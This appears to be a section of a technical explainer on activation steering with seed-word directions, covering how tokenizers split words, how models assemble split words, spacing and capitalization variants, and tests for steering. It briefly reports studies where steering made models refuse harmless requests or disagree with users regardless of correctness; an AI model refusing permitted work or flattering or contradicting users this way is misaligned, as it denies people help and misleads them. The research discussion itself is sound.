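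None of these pieces suggests disgust. The letters "ab" also begin "absent", "hor" begins "horse" and "horizon", and "rence" ends "Lawrence" and "conference". A piece is therefore like a very ambiguous word, since every word that contains it shares the same row. Suppose rows mix their uses by frequency, as static word vectors do, and the intended word accounts for 1% of a piece's uses. If the other uses acted like a single unrelated sense, the row's cosine with the intended meaning would be only about 0.01. It would be somewhat higher if the other uses pointed in many different directions.

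Tokenizers split most dictionary words into several tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, gathered about 339,000 lowercase English words, many of them rare. Llama 2 has a single token for 8,933 of them (roughly 3%) and Gemma 2 2B for 28,006 (roughly 8%). Everyday words are much more likely to have a single token, but a list of near-synonyms for a trait soon includes less common words.

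### Five workarounds

| Workaround | Vector for "abhorrence" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average the pieces | (ab + hor + rence)/3 | Loses their order |
| Sum the pieces | ab + hor + rence | Loses their order and gives long words more weight |
| Take the first piece | ab | Same vector for every word that starts with this piece |
| Take the last piece | rence | Same vector for every word that ends with this piece |
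| Drop the word | none | Leaves only the more frequent words |

Averaging or summing a word's token vectors discards their order, so two different words can end up with the same vector. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, give an example from Gemma 2. Ignoring spaces, the model splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and "mitad", the Spanish word for "half", into "mit" and "ad". They therefore represent a word as an ordered list of unembedding rows, and a concept as an average of such lists. To steer, they compare the model's most likely next tokens with the concept and pick the closest. If the text so far is "I like" and the candidates are "beef", "football" and "fruits", the closest to "vegetarian" is "fruits". This method keeps the order of the pieces, but it doesn't produce a single vector to add to the residual stream.

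The last piece's row in the embedding table doesn't represent the whole word, since the row for "rence" is the same whether "abhor" or "Law" comes before it. Models do assemble a split word at the position of its last piece, as described below, but they do so in the hidden state, several layers up.

Laurent and colleagues use hidden states: they run each word from a list of positive and negative words through the model without a sentence, average the states over the word's pieces, and then average over words. They didn't rely on the final piece because earlier research had found that it provided inconsistent information about sentiment in models such as Llama. Their method is otherwise similar to using a seed list, but the model has already processed the pieces, so the results provide little evidence about averaging table rows. In preliminary tests with Qwen and Llama, adding the full direction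 often produced gibberish, and they then changed only selected entries of the hidden state. Split words are one of many possible causes of the gibberish.

Dropping split words avoids all of these problems, but it removes more words in some languages than in others. Valois and colleagues report that for most models, single tokens cover less than 1% of the words in a multilingual version of WordNet. In English, a usable list will often remain, but it will consist of frequent words, which tend to have more senses. Dropping "equitable" and keeping "fair", for example, may replace a tokenization error with a word-sense error.

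### Counting words or counting pieces

Averaging can mean two different things when a list contains both whole and split words. Suppose the seeds are "hate", which has one token, and "abhorrence", which has three. Pooling all the pieces gives

v = ¼(e(hate) + e(ab) + e(hor) + e(rence))

so the split word gets three quarters of the weight. Averaging within each word first gives

v = ½ e(hate) + ⅙(e(ab) + e(hor) + e(rence))

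and each word gets half. Summing the pieces of each word and then averaging over words gives the same direction as pooling, so it has the same bias towards split words. Laurent and colleagues average within words first, as do Wang and colleagues in their baseline.

Equal weights still don't give the two words equal influence. If all four rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the average of the three pieces has a length of only 0.58, compared with 1 for the unsplit word, because unrelated vectors partly average out.

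| Method | Cosine with "hate" | Cosine with the average of the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all pieces | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Average within words first | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Average within words, then scale each word to length 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Scaling restores the balance, but it may not be desirable, because the pieces of "abhorrence" probably contain little of its meaning and a shorter average limits the error they add.

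Uneven splitting can also distort a direction computed by subtracting one word list from another. If most of the wanted words are whole and most of the opposing words are split, the subtraction compares whole words with fragments as well as one concept with the other. If the fragments' rows share a feature, such as one for rarely starting a sentence, that feature would enter the direction. Such shared features are plausible but would need checking in each model.

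### How a model assembles a split word

Models process split words well enough in ordinary text, so they must combine the pieces somewhere, a process called detokenization. To study it, Busigin and Pinter took words that have their own token and split them artificially, so that the whole word's hidden state could serve as the correct answer. They ran each word through Llama 2 7B both whole and split, then measured the cosine between the whole word's hidden state and that of the split word's last piece, both taken near the end of the model.

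The cosine also predicted whether splitting a word would change the model's most likely next token. That token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest cosines, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", as it did for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, splitting "shown" into "show" and "n" led to "nights", while "sh" and "own" worked well. In both cases, the split that looks sensible to a reader failed, so a seed word can cause errors even when its pieces are recognisable. Busigin and Pinter chose several of these examples for their extreme contrast.

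For a word in two pieces, such as "po" and "or", the process in Llama 2 7B goes roughly as follows, counting layers from 0:

1. At the start, the position of "or" contains only the table row for "or".
2. In layer 1, attention carries a signal about "po" to the position of "or".
3. The feed-forward part of layer 1 combines this signal with what is already there, which moves the state towards the one for "poor".
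4. The next few layers complete the word.

Busigin and Pinter tested the steps by activation patching, copying one component's output from one run into another. They first used pairs of words with the same last piece, such as "poor", which the model assembles well from "po" and "or", and "error", which it assembles badly from "err" and "or". Copying layer 1's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a well-assembled "poor". By a slightly different measure, the same operation closed 51% of the gap for split words but only 6% for ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Attention therefore plays a role within split words that it mostly doesn't play between separate words.

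They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, since it carried the same signal about "fo" in both runs. Copying layer 1's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries information about which piece came before, and the feed-forward part determines what the two pieces mean together.

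The signal from attention is small. The three most important attention heads write vectors whose cosine with the whole word's table row averages just 0.05. For words that the model normally assembled well, removing the feed-forward output of layer 1 at the last piece lowered the final cosine from 0.95 to 0.78.

Words split into more pieces take more layers. In Llama 2 7B, patching the whole residual stream at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. The middle pieces pass on information about the first, and several can do this in parallel. The next table gives the layer at which 80% of the gap had closed in five of the twelve models.

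| Model | Number of layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

The models differ mainly in how they represent position. Llama and Gemma encode the distance between tokens directly in attention, while OPT and GPT-2 learn a vector for each absolute position and take longer.

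The figures for GPT-2 XL may help explain the failed anger test, which used two split words. If the model takes until about layer 7 to assemble a split word, only the layer-20 vector came from complete words, and the weaker vectors from the embedding table and layer 2 came from fragments. Other processing also happens between layers 2 and 20, so this can only be part of the explanation.

### Words that are always split

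Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also have a single token. Most seeds that cause trouble are always split, so they have no single-token version for comparison. *From Tokens to Words*, by Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), also covers these words. They inserted the hidden state from a word's last piece into a new prompt that asked Llama 2 7B to repeat the word. With states from around layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces correctly for 64% of the words. For 23%, it failed with the state from every layer. Some seed words may therefore have no usable whole-word vector anywhere in the model, or at least none that this test can find.

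Kaplan and colleagues also found that the last piece of a split word attends strongly to the previous piece in the first two or three layers, then very little. Feed-forward outputs resembling the whole word appear a few layers later. In a test on artificially split words, such as "eating" split into "eat" and "ing", they removed those outputs, which made up about 5% of the feed-forward outputs across all layers. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect.

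The two studies agree on the division of labour but disagree about how the feed-forward part works. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as looking up a stored word. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup because the word became gradually more complete as they scaled up layer 1's feed-forward output. That test doesn't seem decisive, since gradually scaling a vector could have a gradual effect even if the vector came from a lookup. Either way, the word's vector comes from the layers and not from the embedding table.

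Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, reached a compatible result for GPT-2 by working out from its weights alone which earlier tokens the first attention layer favours. When the current token is "tarian", one head gives "Liber" the highest score in the whole vocabulary, as it should for "Libertarian". Another part of the calculation favours nearby tokens, whatever they are. Assembling a word thus depends on having the right tokens next to each other and in the right order.

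### How well an average replaces the word

Kaplan and colleagues also tested averaging the pieces of a word, though not for steering. They gave Llama 2 7B new tokens for words that it normally splits, each with a new row in both tables. One version averaged the rows of the pieces to make the new rows. The other took the hidden state at the last piece, from the first layer where the model could repeat the word, and mapped it back into the two tables. In both versions, they then briefly trained only the new rows. The table shows how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct, over all the text.

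| Text | Original model | Rows from averaged pieces | Rows from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The averaged rows made the model worse everywhere, and severely worse in Arabic. On English Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted a new token 7.1% of the time with averaged rows and 17.1% with rows from hidden states.

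This is the best evidence here that the average of a word's pieces is a poor substitute for the word. The test conditions favored the averages, because each one took the word's place in the text and every later layer could process it. The study changed the input and output tables at the same time, so it can't separate the effects of bad input rows from those of bad output rows.

### Adding an average to the residual stream

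When the average is used for steering, the model is even less likely to process it as a word. In ordinary text, "ab", "hor" and "rence" occupy three neighbouring positions, and attention carries information from one to the next. A seed-word direction instead adds a third of each piece's vector at every position, and averaging has already removed the pieces' order.

The layer at which the direction is added also matters. Wang and colleagues added their seed-word direction at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. This model wasn't among the twelve that Busigin and Pinter studied, but it represents position in the same way as Llama 2, which took until layer 6 to assemble a word from six pieces. An average added at layer 11 would therefore enter after the layers that do most of the assembling. Those layers could process an average added at layer 0, but it would still be a blend that never occurred in their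 training.

These conclusions are inferences from how models process split words. None of the detokenization studies adds the average of a split word's token vectors to the residual stream and tracks what happens to it.

### Tool names that begin alike

The closest measurements come from names of software tools. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports steering models from one tool to another, for example from checking the weather to searching the web. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of two or three example requests for each tool, subtracted one tool's average from the other's, and added the difference at the end of a new request. Across eight models, this led to a call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of tool pairs.

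Four of the 15 tools had names starting with the token "get": get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions. Steering at the last layer affected only the first token of the name. Steering from get_weather towards get_news therefore promoted "get", which the model was about to write anyway, and the model then completed "get_weather". None of the eight models switched between two of these tools. From any other tool, steering could reach at most one of the four, because "get" always led to the same ending for a given request. Steering could therefore work for at most 165 of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, and it worked for 161 to 163 of them in the three best models. When every tool had a unique first token, Gemma 3 4B's success rate rose from 56% to 89%.

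As a control, Wu and colleagues built directions from the unembedding table by subtracting one name's first-token row from the other's. These are seed-word directions that use the first-piece workaround. When both names start with "get", the difference is zero, so the pair gives no direction. For the other pairs, they scaled the difference to the same length as the direction from hidden states and compared the two on about 100 pairs.

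| Model | Layer | Direction from hidden states | Direction from first-token rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 44% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 23 | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 35 (last) | 67% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 26% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 (last) | 53% | 73% |

Rows from the unembedding table worked better at the last layer and worse in the middle, as the direct path would suggest. The first token of a name can therefore be a good seed for steering towards that name at a late layer, provided that no competing name starts with the same token. The test measures whether the model produces the right name, so it doesn't show that the rows contain the meaning of the tool.

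Summing the rows of a full name avoids the zero. If get_news and get_weather each split into "get" and one other piece, subtracting the sums cancels "get" and leaves the difference between "news" and "weather". Averages cancel the shared piece only when both names have the same number of pieces. If one name has two pieces and the other has three, "get" has a weight of 1/2 in one average and 1/3 in the other, so a sixth of it remains. Sums are therefore better for comparing two names that share a piece, although they give split words too much weight in a longer list.

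Wu and colleagues used such sums only to check how closely their hidden-state directions aligned with the names. In Gemma 3 4B, the average cosine was 0.185 with full-name sums and 0.190 with first tokens. In Qwen 3 4B, it was 0.249 with full-name sums and 0.243 with first tokens. They didn't steer with the sums, so it is unclear whether a sum would have switched get_weather to get_news.

### Errors to expect in the text

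If a model has a tied embedding table whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles, adding the average of "ab", "hor" and "rence" at strength α raises each piece's logit by α/3 at every step through the direct path. Over the three steps needed to write "abhorrence", these increases add up to α, the same as a whole-word seed would get in one step. But the direction also promotes "rence" where a new word should begin and "ab" in the middle of other words.

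Two kinds of error seem likely. The model may write a promoted piece of a word and continue it into a more common word, so steering towards "abhorrence" could produce "horizon". It may also produce a non-word by writing a word's ending where a beginning belongs, as GPT-2-XL did with "appelle". Stronger steering should make both errors more frequent.

Wu and colleagues measured an error similar to the first. When they increased the number of tools from 15 to 150, steering nearly always produced the right first token, but in three models the full name was correct only 20–25% of the time, down from 63–75%. At least 90% of the wrong names started with the target's first word and ended as another tool's name. When they replaced the names with labels that all begin the same way, such as tool_00 and tool_01, steering switched at most 2 of 210 pairs in each of seven models, compared with at least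 187 for readable names.

These numbers probably don't carry over directly to seed words. The tool directions came from hidden states, and Wu and colleagues applied them once, before the name began. A seed-word direction usually acts at every step, so it could also help or disrupt the later tokens. None of the studies described here counts how often an averaged seed turns into another word or a non-word.

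## Leading spaces and capital letters

A tokenizer may keep a word whole when a space precedes it and split it otherwise. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer has a single token for "dignity" with a leading space, but splits the word into "d", "ign" and "ity" without one. With a tokenizer like this, someone who types the seed without a space gets three fragments, even though the embedding table has a row for the whole word.

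### One word, several tokens

Most tokenizers attach each space to the word after it, because a separate token for every space would nearly double the length of ordinary text. The vocabulary then needs another entry for the same word without a preceding space, such as after an opening quotation mark. In cl100k, the tokenizer of GPT-4, the two occurrences of "to" in "to be or not to be" are different tokens. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) gives this example and counts such duplicates. A word can have up to six forms: lower case, initial capital or all capitals, each with or without a space. Among the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each. For 5,178 words, one form is a single token while the other splits into two or more.

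Each form has its own row, which training adjusts only when that form occurs, so the rarer form of a common word can receive as little training as a rare word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) also counts variants with neighbouring special characters and finds 22 distinct tokens among the forms of one word.

Capital letters often change the split as well. The table shows examples from Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*.

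| Tokenizer | "running" | "RUNNING" | "unbelievably" | "UNBELIEVABLY" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | running | RUN, NING | un, belie, vably | UN, BEL, IE, V, AB, LY |
| Gemma 2 | running | RUNNING | un, bel, iev, ably | UN, BEL, IEV, AB, LY |
| Mistral | running | R, UN, NING | un, bel, iev, ably | UN, B, EL, I, EV, AB, LY |
| Qwen 2.5 | running | RUN, NING | un, belie, vably | UN, BEL, IE, V, AB, LY |

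The paper's text gives two tokens for "unbelievably" in Llama 3, but its table shows three. Capitalizing only the first letter leaves "running" as one token in all four tokenizers and changes only the first token of "unbelievably". If the rows in Llama 3 had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the averages for "unbelievably" and "Unbelievably" would have a cosine of 0.67. "UNBELIEVABLY" shares no rows with either word, so its average would have a cosine of 0 with both.

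### How similar the forms are

In *Lost in Space* (2025), Hamilton and Mimno compared the rows of tokens that differ only by a leading space, such as "culture" with and without one. The average cosine similarity was 0.369 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.386 in the 70B version, compared with 0.016 and 0.008 for random pairs of tokens. The two forms are related but far from interchangeable, so looking up the wrong one gives a vector that points only loosely in the intended direction.

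Hamilton and Mimno also tokenized 16 GB of text and found that the tokenizers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen produced the spaced forms about 2.5 to 2.7 times as often as the matching unspaced forms. The row for the lower-case word with a leading space has probably had the most training, so that form is a sensible default for a single lookup.

A word's written forms may be closer together after a model has processed them. Khamassi and colleagues wrote each word from an English dictionary in four forms (with or without a leading space, and with or without an initial capital) and obtained a vector for each form from text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model for comparing texts. The 25 nearest neighbours of "dignity" with a leading space included all four forms of "dignified". Most of the other neighbours, such as "decency" and "honor", were related to it in meaning but shared none of its tokens.

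Spelling still had some influence. The fifth-nearest neighbour of "fairness" was "farness", ahead of "rightful" and "justness", perhaps because the model treats this rare word as a misspelling of "fairness". "Well-being" was also closer to the old spelling "wellfare" (0.576) than to "welfare" (0.537). The model computes these vectors from the whole string, so they are weak evidence about the rows of an embedding table.

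### Averaging strengthens a shared form

If every seed in a list has a leading space, averaging preserves whatever their rows have in common because of it, just as it preserves a shared unwanted sense. Suppose each row has length 1 and consists of

e(wᵢ) = 0.6c + 0.3s + 0.742rᵢ

where c is the concept, s is a feature meaning "has a leading space" and rᵢ is the rest of the word's row. All these directions are at right angles to each other. In an average of several seeds, the remainders partly cancel, so its cosines with both c and s rise.

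| Number of seeds | Cosine with the concept | Cosine with the spacing feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

The spacing feature stays half as strong as the concept no matter how long the list is. The numbers are illustrative, and the same calculation applies to capital letters.

Hamilton and Mimno did not look for a shared spacing feature, but their random pairs give a rough idea of how large it could be. Suppose half of all tokens have a leading space and a spacing component of size s, and the other half have neither. A quarter of random pairs would then share the feature, which would add s²/4 to the average cosine across all random pairs. If nothing else lowered that average, the measured 0.016 would limit s to about 0.25 in the 8B model, and 0.008 would limit it to about 0.18 in the 70B model. The assumed 0.3 may therefore be somewhat high.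 However, if unspaced tokens have the same feature with the opposite sign, the contributions of matching and mismatched pairs cancel out, and the random pairs give no limit. Subtracting each unspaced row from its spaced twin and checking whether the differences point the same way would measure the feature more directly.

As with word senses, subtracting an opposing list removes the feature only if both lists share it. If the wanted words have leading spaces and the opposing words don't, the feature remains in full, or doubles if unspaced words have it with the opposite sign.

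### What this does to the text

The effects on steered text are predictions from the direct path. For example, a model might have a tied embedding table with rows of length 1, and a word's spaced and unspaced forms might have a cosine of 0.37, the value in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the row for "honest" with a leading space at strength 5 would then raise the logit of that form by 5, but the logit of the unspaced form by only 1.85.

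In the middle of a sentence, the spaced form is usually correct. After an opening quotation mark or at the start of a line, the correct form is unspaced and often capitalized. The context strongly favours that form, so moderate steering would probably just be less effective there. At higher strengths, the model might write a stray space after the quotation mark. Stray spaces are a bigger problem in code, where a space inside a variable name such as "is_honest" can stop a program from working.

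A general spacing feature would affect other words too. If the 20-seed average above is scaled to length 1 and added at strength 5, its spacing component raises the logit of every spaced token by 5 × 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.65. This nearly doubles the odds of each spaced token relative to each unspaced one. Word endings and most punctuation marks are unspaced, so the model might leave words unfinished or omit commas. An evaluator would probably attribute this to general damage, not to the spaces in the seed list.

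Some evidence suggests that the written form of an answer can also affect its content. Hamilton and Mimno asked models to rate or classify pairs of texts while restricting which tokens they could use to answer. When Llama 3.1 8B rated the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, its rating depended on whether the permitted digits had leading spaces. Across their tests, allowing spaced tokens improved performance by 5% to 10%. Starting the answer on a new line also helped, and the leading space then made little further difference. These experiments restricted the output and added no vector, but they suggest that pushing a model towards an unsuitable form could affect the content of its answer as well as the formatting.

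### Capitals and attention

Capital letters also affect how a model processes a prompt. Dillitzer and colleagues changed only the capitalisation of benchmark questions and measured how much attention went to the part containing the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this part normally received about 3% to 6% of the attention, depending on the benchmark. Writing it in capitals and everything else in lower case raised the share by an average of 2.05 percentage points. Alternating capitals, as in "tArGeT", raised it by 2.75 points but made the answers less accurate.

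Full capitals often improved accuracy, in one case raising Llama 3.1 8B's score on a multiple-choice test from 29.6% to 44.4%. But the capitals marked the answer itself, so they probably revealed it. The paper reports that capitals had almost no effect on attention in two reasoning models. However, attention to the answer was already much lower in these models, and in one of them the relative increase was similar to Qwen2.5-7B's.

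The difference between forms persists through much of the network. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine similarity between hidden states for capitalised text and those for the normal version was only 0.50. Dillitzer and colleagues argue that splitting doesn't explain the attention effect, because full capitals still raised attention by 0.54 points in sentences where, they say, the token IDs stayed the same. Identical token IDs would give identical results, so presumably only the number of tokens matched. The 0.54-point rise is also much smaller than the 2-point effect, so splitting may well account for part of that effect, although the two figures may come from different texts.

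These results concern capitals in prompts, so their relevance to steering is only inferred. A direction built from capitalised seeds might encode emphasis as well as make capitals more likely. Adding it at every position changes all the attention keys by roughly the same amount. Attention depends on differences between scores, so the changed keys alone shouldn't draw attention to any one word. Adding the direction at only a few positions could increase attention to those positions.

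### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to include every written form of each seed word, averaging the forms of each word before averaging over the list, as with split words. When the spaced and unspaced rows have a cosine of 0.37, their average has a cosine of 0.83 with each, so steering favours neither form and the context can determine which one appears. Mixing the forms also halves the general spacing feature if unspaced words lack it, and cancels it if they have its opposite.

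However, the extra forms can introduce other errors. Many all-capitals forms split into several tokens, and some that stay whole have poorly trained rows. Capitals can also change a word's meaning. For example, "frank" is a reasonable seed for honesty, but "Frank" is usually a name. Including only forms that stay whole and keep the intended meaning avoids most of these errors, but someone has to check each form, and some words will be left with only one.

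Another option is to subtract the mean of ordinary words written in the same way. If these words have the same 0.3 spacing component as the seeds but no concept component, the spacing feature cancels. In the example with 20 seeds, subtracting the mean of 1,000 ordinary words raises the cosine with the concept from 0.87 to 0.96. With only 20 ordinary words, it reaches 0.91, because their remainders average out less completely. The method therefore needs a long list of neutral words, which should also match the seeds in part of speech and number of tokens, since any mismatch adds a new error.

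Subtracting this mean removes the general preference for words with a leading space, but not the preference for the listed form of "honest". The direction still contains the row for "honest" with a leading space, which only partly resembles the row for "honest" without one. Combining both repairs addresses both preferences, provided that the neutral list has the same mixture of forms as the seeds.

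A third approach merges the variants automatically. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Lei, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces LENS, a method for comparing texts. LENS groups similar rows of Mistral-7B's 32,000-row unembedding table into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average. One cluster contains "review", "Review", "reviews" and "reviewed". Using 8,000 clusters gave better text embeddings than keeping all the tokens separate. For steering, one could replace each seed word's row with the average of its cluster.

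But similar rows don't always belong to the same word. Lei and colleagues found "weather" in a cluster with "rather", while "COUNT" was in a different cluster from "count" and "Count". Using fewer clusters merges more variants but also more unrelated words. With 4,000 clusters, the average score on a set of question-answering tests fell from 52.8 to 50.3, possibly because the clusters had become too broad. Lei and colleagues also trained the model further after merging the rows, so it could adapt to them. Steering alone doesn't give the model that chance. Anyone using this repair would have to check every seed's cluster. Grouping tokens by their letters, ignoring spaces and capitals, would keep "weather" and "rather" apart, but it would still merge "frank" with "Frank".

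Developers could also prevent much of the duplication when they build the tokenizer. Land and Meister mark word boundaries explicitly, so that a whole word has the same token whether or not a space precedes it, and they use separate codes for capitals. In small models trained from scratch, this slightly improved the prediction of English and Russian text but not Korean. Some duplicates that differ only in capitals remain, and the method can't be used to steer an existing model because it requires training a new one.

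*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* keeps the separate tokens but adds information about each token's letters to its embedding, which also requires changing the model. This should make the embeddings of a word's variants more similar, but it could do the same for unrelated words with similar spellings, such as "fairness" and "farness".

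## Testing and repairing a seed list

Bad steering looks much the same whatever causes it. If a direction built from "safe", "secure" and "sound" fails to make a text more reassuring, one of the words could be ambiguous, the lookup could have used the wrong written form of a word, or the layer and strength could be unsuitable. The tests below should tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. They draw mostly on research into contextual directions, and no study described here has tried the whole sequence on a seed list.

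### Checks before steering

The first check is to print the tokens of every seed in lower case, with an initial capital, and in full capitals, each with and without a leading space. This shows which seeds are single tokens and which row the lookup used.

The second test is to rank all the tokens in the vocabulary by their cosine similarity to the direction. The seeds and their variants usually come first, so the next 30 or so tokens are more informative. For the safety list, "harmless" and "protected" would suggest that the direction captures the intended meaning, "vault" and "locker" that it captures the strongbox sense of "safe", and "safari" that it captures spelling. In a model with untied embeddings, the direction's neighbours in the unembedding table show which tokens the direct path will promote.

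Comparing a seed list's nearest tokens with those of an unrelated list also helps. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. For all three genres, the five tokens nearest to the average were "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". If a safety list and a cooking list have the same nearest tokens, a shared component is probably masking the concepts.

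The third check is to leave out one seed at a time and compare the new direction with the old one. Some change is normal. If the n seed rows have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two directions is √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.82 for three seeds and 0.95 for ten. A seed that changes the direction much more than the others is dominating the list, perhaps because its row is longer. In a list of five, if one row is twice as long as the rest, removing it gives a cosine of 0.71, while removing any other seed gives 0.94. The neighbours that disappear with a seed also show which sense of the word it contributed. For example, if "vault" disappears when "safe" is removed, "safe" was contributing its strongbox sense.

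One way to check whether a seed belongs is to leave it out and compare it with the average of the others. A cosine near zero suggests that it shares little with them. A high cosine is a good sign, but the words may share an unwanted sense. For contextual directions, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. The size of the differences seems less useful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between steering quality and the distance between positive and negative activations across 50 behaviours. These checks can find faults in a list, but a list that passes them may still steer poorly.

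### A matched set for reading

The next test scores sentences that separate the word "safe" from the idea of safety.

| Type | Sentence | Score if the direction follows meaning | Score if it follows form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The ladder is safe to climb. | High | High |
| Same meaning without the word | The ladder will hold anyone who climbs it. | High | Neutral |
| Another sense | The ladder is next to the safe. | Neutral | High |
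| Negated | The ladder is not safe to climb. | Low | High |
| Sarcastic | Half the rungs are missing. What a safe ladder. | Low | High |
| Unrelated | The ladder is made of wood. | Neutral | Neutral |

The score comes from the hidden state at the final full stop, which follows the whole sentence and is the same token in all six cases. In the sarcastic example, the mention of the missing rungs comes before "safe", so the hidden state at "safe" can reflect it too.

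Subtracting the unrelated sentence's score from the others removes any constant offset. If the second sentence then scores high and the third near zero, the direction follows the meaning of the word. The reverse pattern indicates that it follows the spelling. A direction can score both sentences correctly and still give "not safe" a high score, which means it captures the right sense of the word but not the effect of the rest of the sentence. One set of sentences is too noisy to rely on, so the test needs perhaps 20 sets about bridges, medicines and other subjects. Braun gives examples that could be adapted for other concepts, such as "Not too bad actually" for sentiment.

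The result depends on the layer. At the embedding table, a direction can only respond to a word's form. In later layers, a good result may reflect how well the model has processed the sentence, but steering with the direction doesn't include that processing. A direction that passes this test still has to pass a steering test.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a steering test to separate form from meaning. They gave four models multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They built contextual directions from the hidden states just before the answer, then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. Steering still mostly moved the models towards the old letters, although a direction towards "expected" should favour whichever letter stands for "expected". With the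 original letters, steering shifted the log-probability margin towards the target answer by 4.63. After reassignment, it shifted the margin towards the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, and towards the correct meaning by between −0.97 and 2.18.

The result varied between models and tasks, and on a set of moral judgements the directions followed meaning more than letters. Still, it shows that a direction made from full prompts can carry form as well as meaning. The same design could work for seed words. After "The ladder looked", one could measure how much steering raises "safe" relative to "dangerous", then do the same for "sturdy" and "rickety", which are on neither seed list. If steering shifts only the first pair, the direction probably carries little beyond the seed words themselves.

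### Controls for steering

The usual control is a random vector of the same length. With 19 such vectors, a direction no better than random would outperform all of them only 5% of the time.

Models are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so vectors of equal length can disturb the text by different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore adjusted the strength of each vector until it shifted next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. In Qwen3-14B, they compared a contextual direction meant to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) with 960 control directions. The random controls had 26.5% of its effect on average. Other controls, built from the model's hidden states, pointed partly the same way as the real direction, and those with a cosine of about 0.3 to it had 73% of its effect.

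Beating random vectors therefore doesn't show that a seed-word direction is closely aligned with its concept, because a loosely aligned direction could easily beat them too. These figures cover one behaviour at one layer, and Luo and colleagues calculated the cosines only after the main experiment.

A stricter control replaces the seeds with unrelated words of similar frequency, in the same written form and with the same number of tokens. This changes the concept but keeps the rest of the method the same. Shuffling words between the wanted and opposing lists is a poor substitute. With three pairs, randomly swapping the words within each pair gives the original direction or its exact reverse one time in four. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem even with a much larger set of prompt pairs: a quarter of their shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original.

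Steering with each seed alone, scaled to the same length as the full direction, shows whether averaging helped. If "safe" does as well as the whole list, the other words add nothing. Testing the seeds separately also shows which one causes an error, for example if the output mentions strongboxes only when "safe" is the seed.

The direction built from the seed list should also be compared with a contextual direction for the same concept. Layer and strength should be tuned separately for each direction, using prompts kept out of the final test. If the contextual direction also fails, changing the seeds is unlikely to help.

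Finally, unrelated prompts show whether steering changes text it should leave alone. To test refusal steering, Wang and colleagues used harmless requests such as "Draft a short resignation letter for me." A standard contextual direction raised the refusal score on these prompts from 0.08 to 0.58 out of 2, but raised perplexity by only 0.21. A perplexity check alone could easily miss the excess refusals because the text stayed fairly fluent.

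Tests of traits such as honesty need mirrored prompts too. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong about the fact and one in which the user is right. They tested two models, each with two scoring methods. Steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. In those three, the direction seems to have made the model disagree with users in general, which a test with only mistaken users would have counted as success.

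### Scoring the text

Counting seed words in the output is the easiest way to score steering, but it gives a high score to a direction that promotes only those words, which is the error the test is supposed to find. "The ladder is not safe" and "the safe was empty" both count as successes, while "the ladder will hold anyone who climbs it" does not. Counting other safety words instead is better, but the direct path also promotes tokens whose unembedding rows are similar to those of the seed words.

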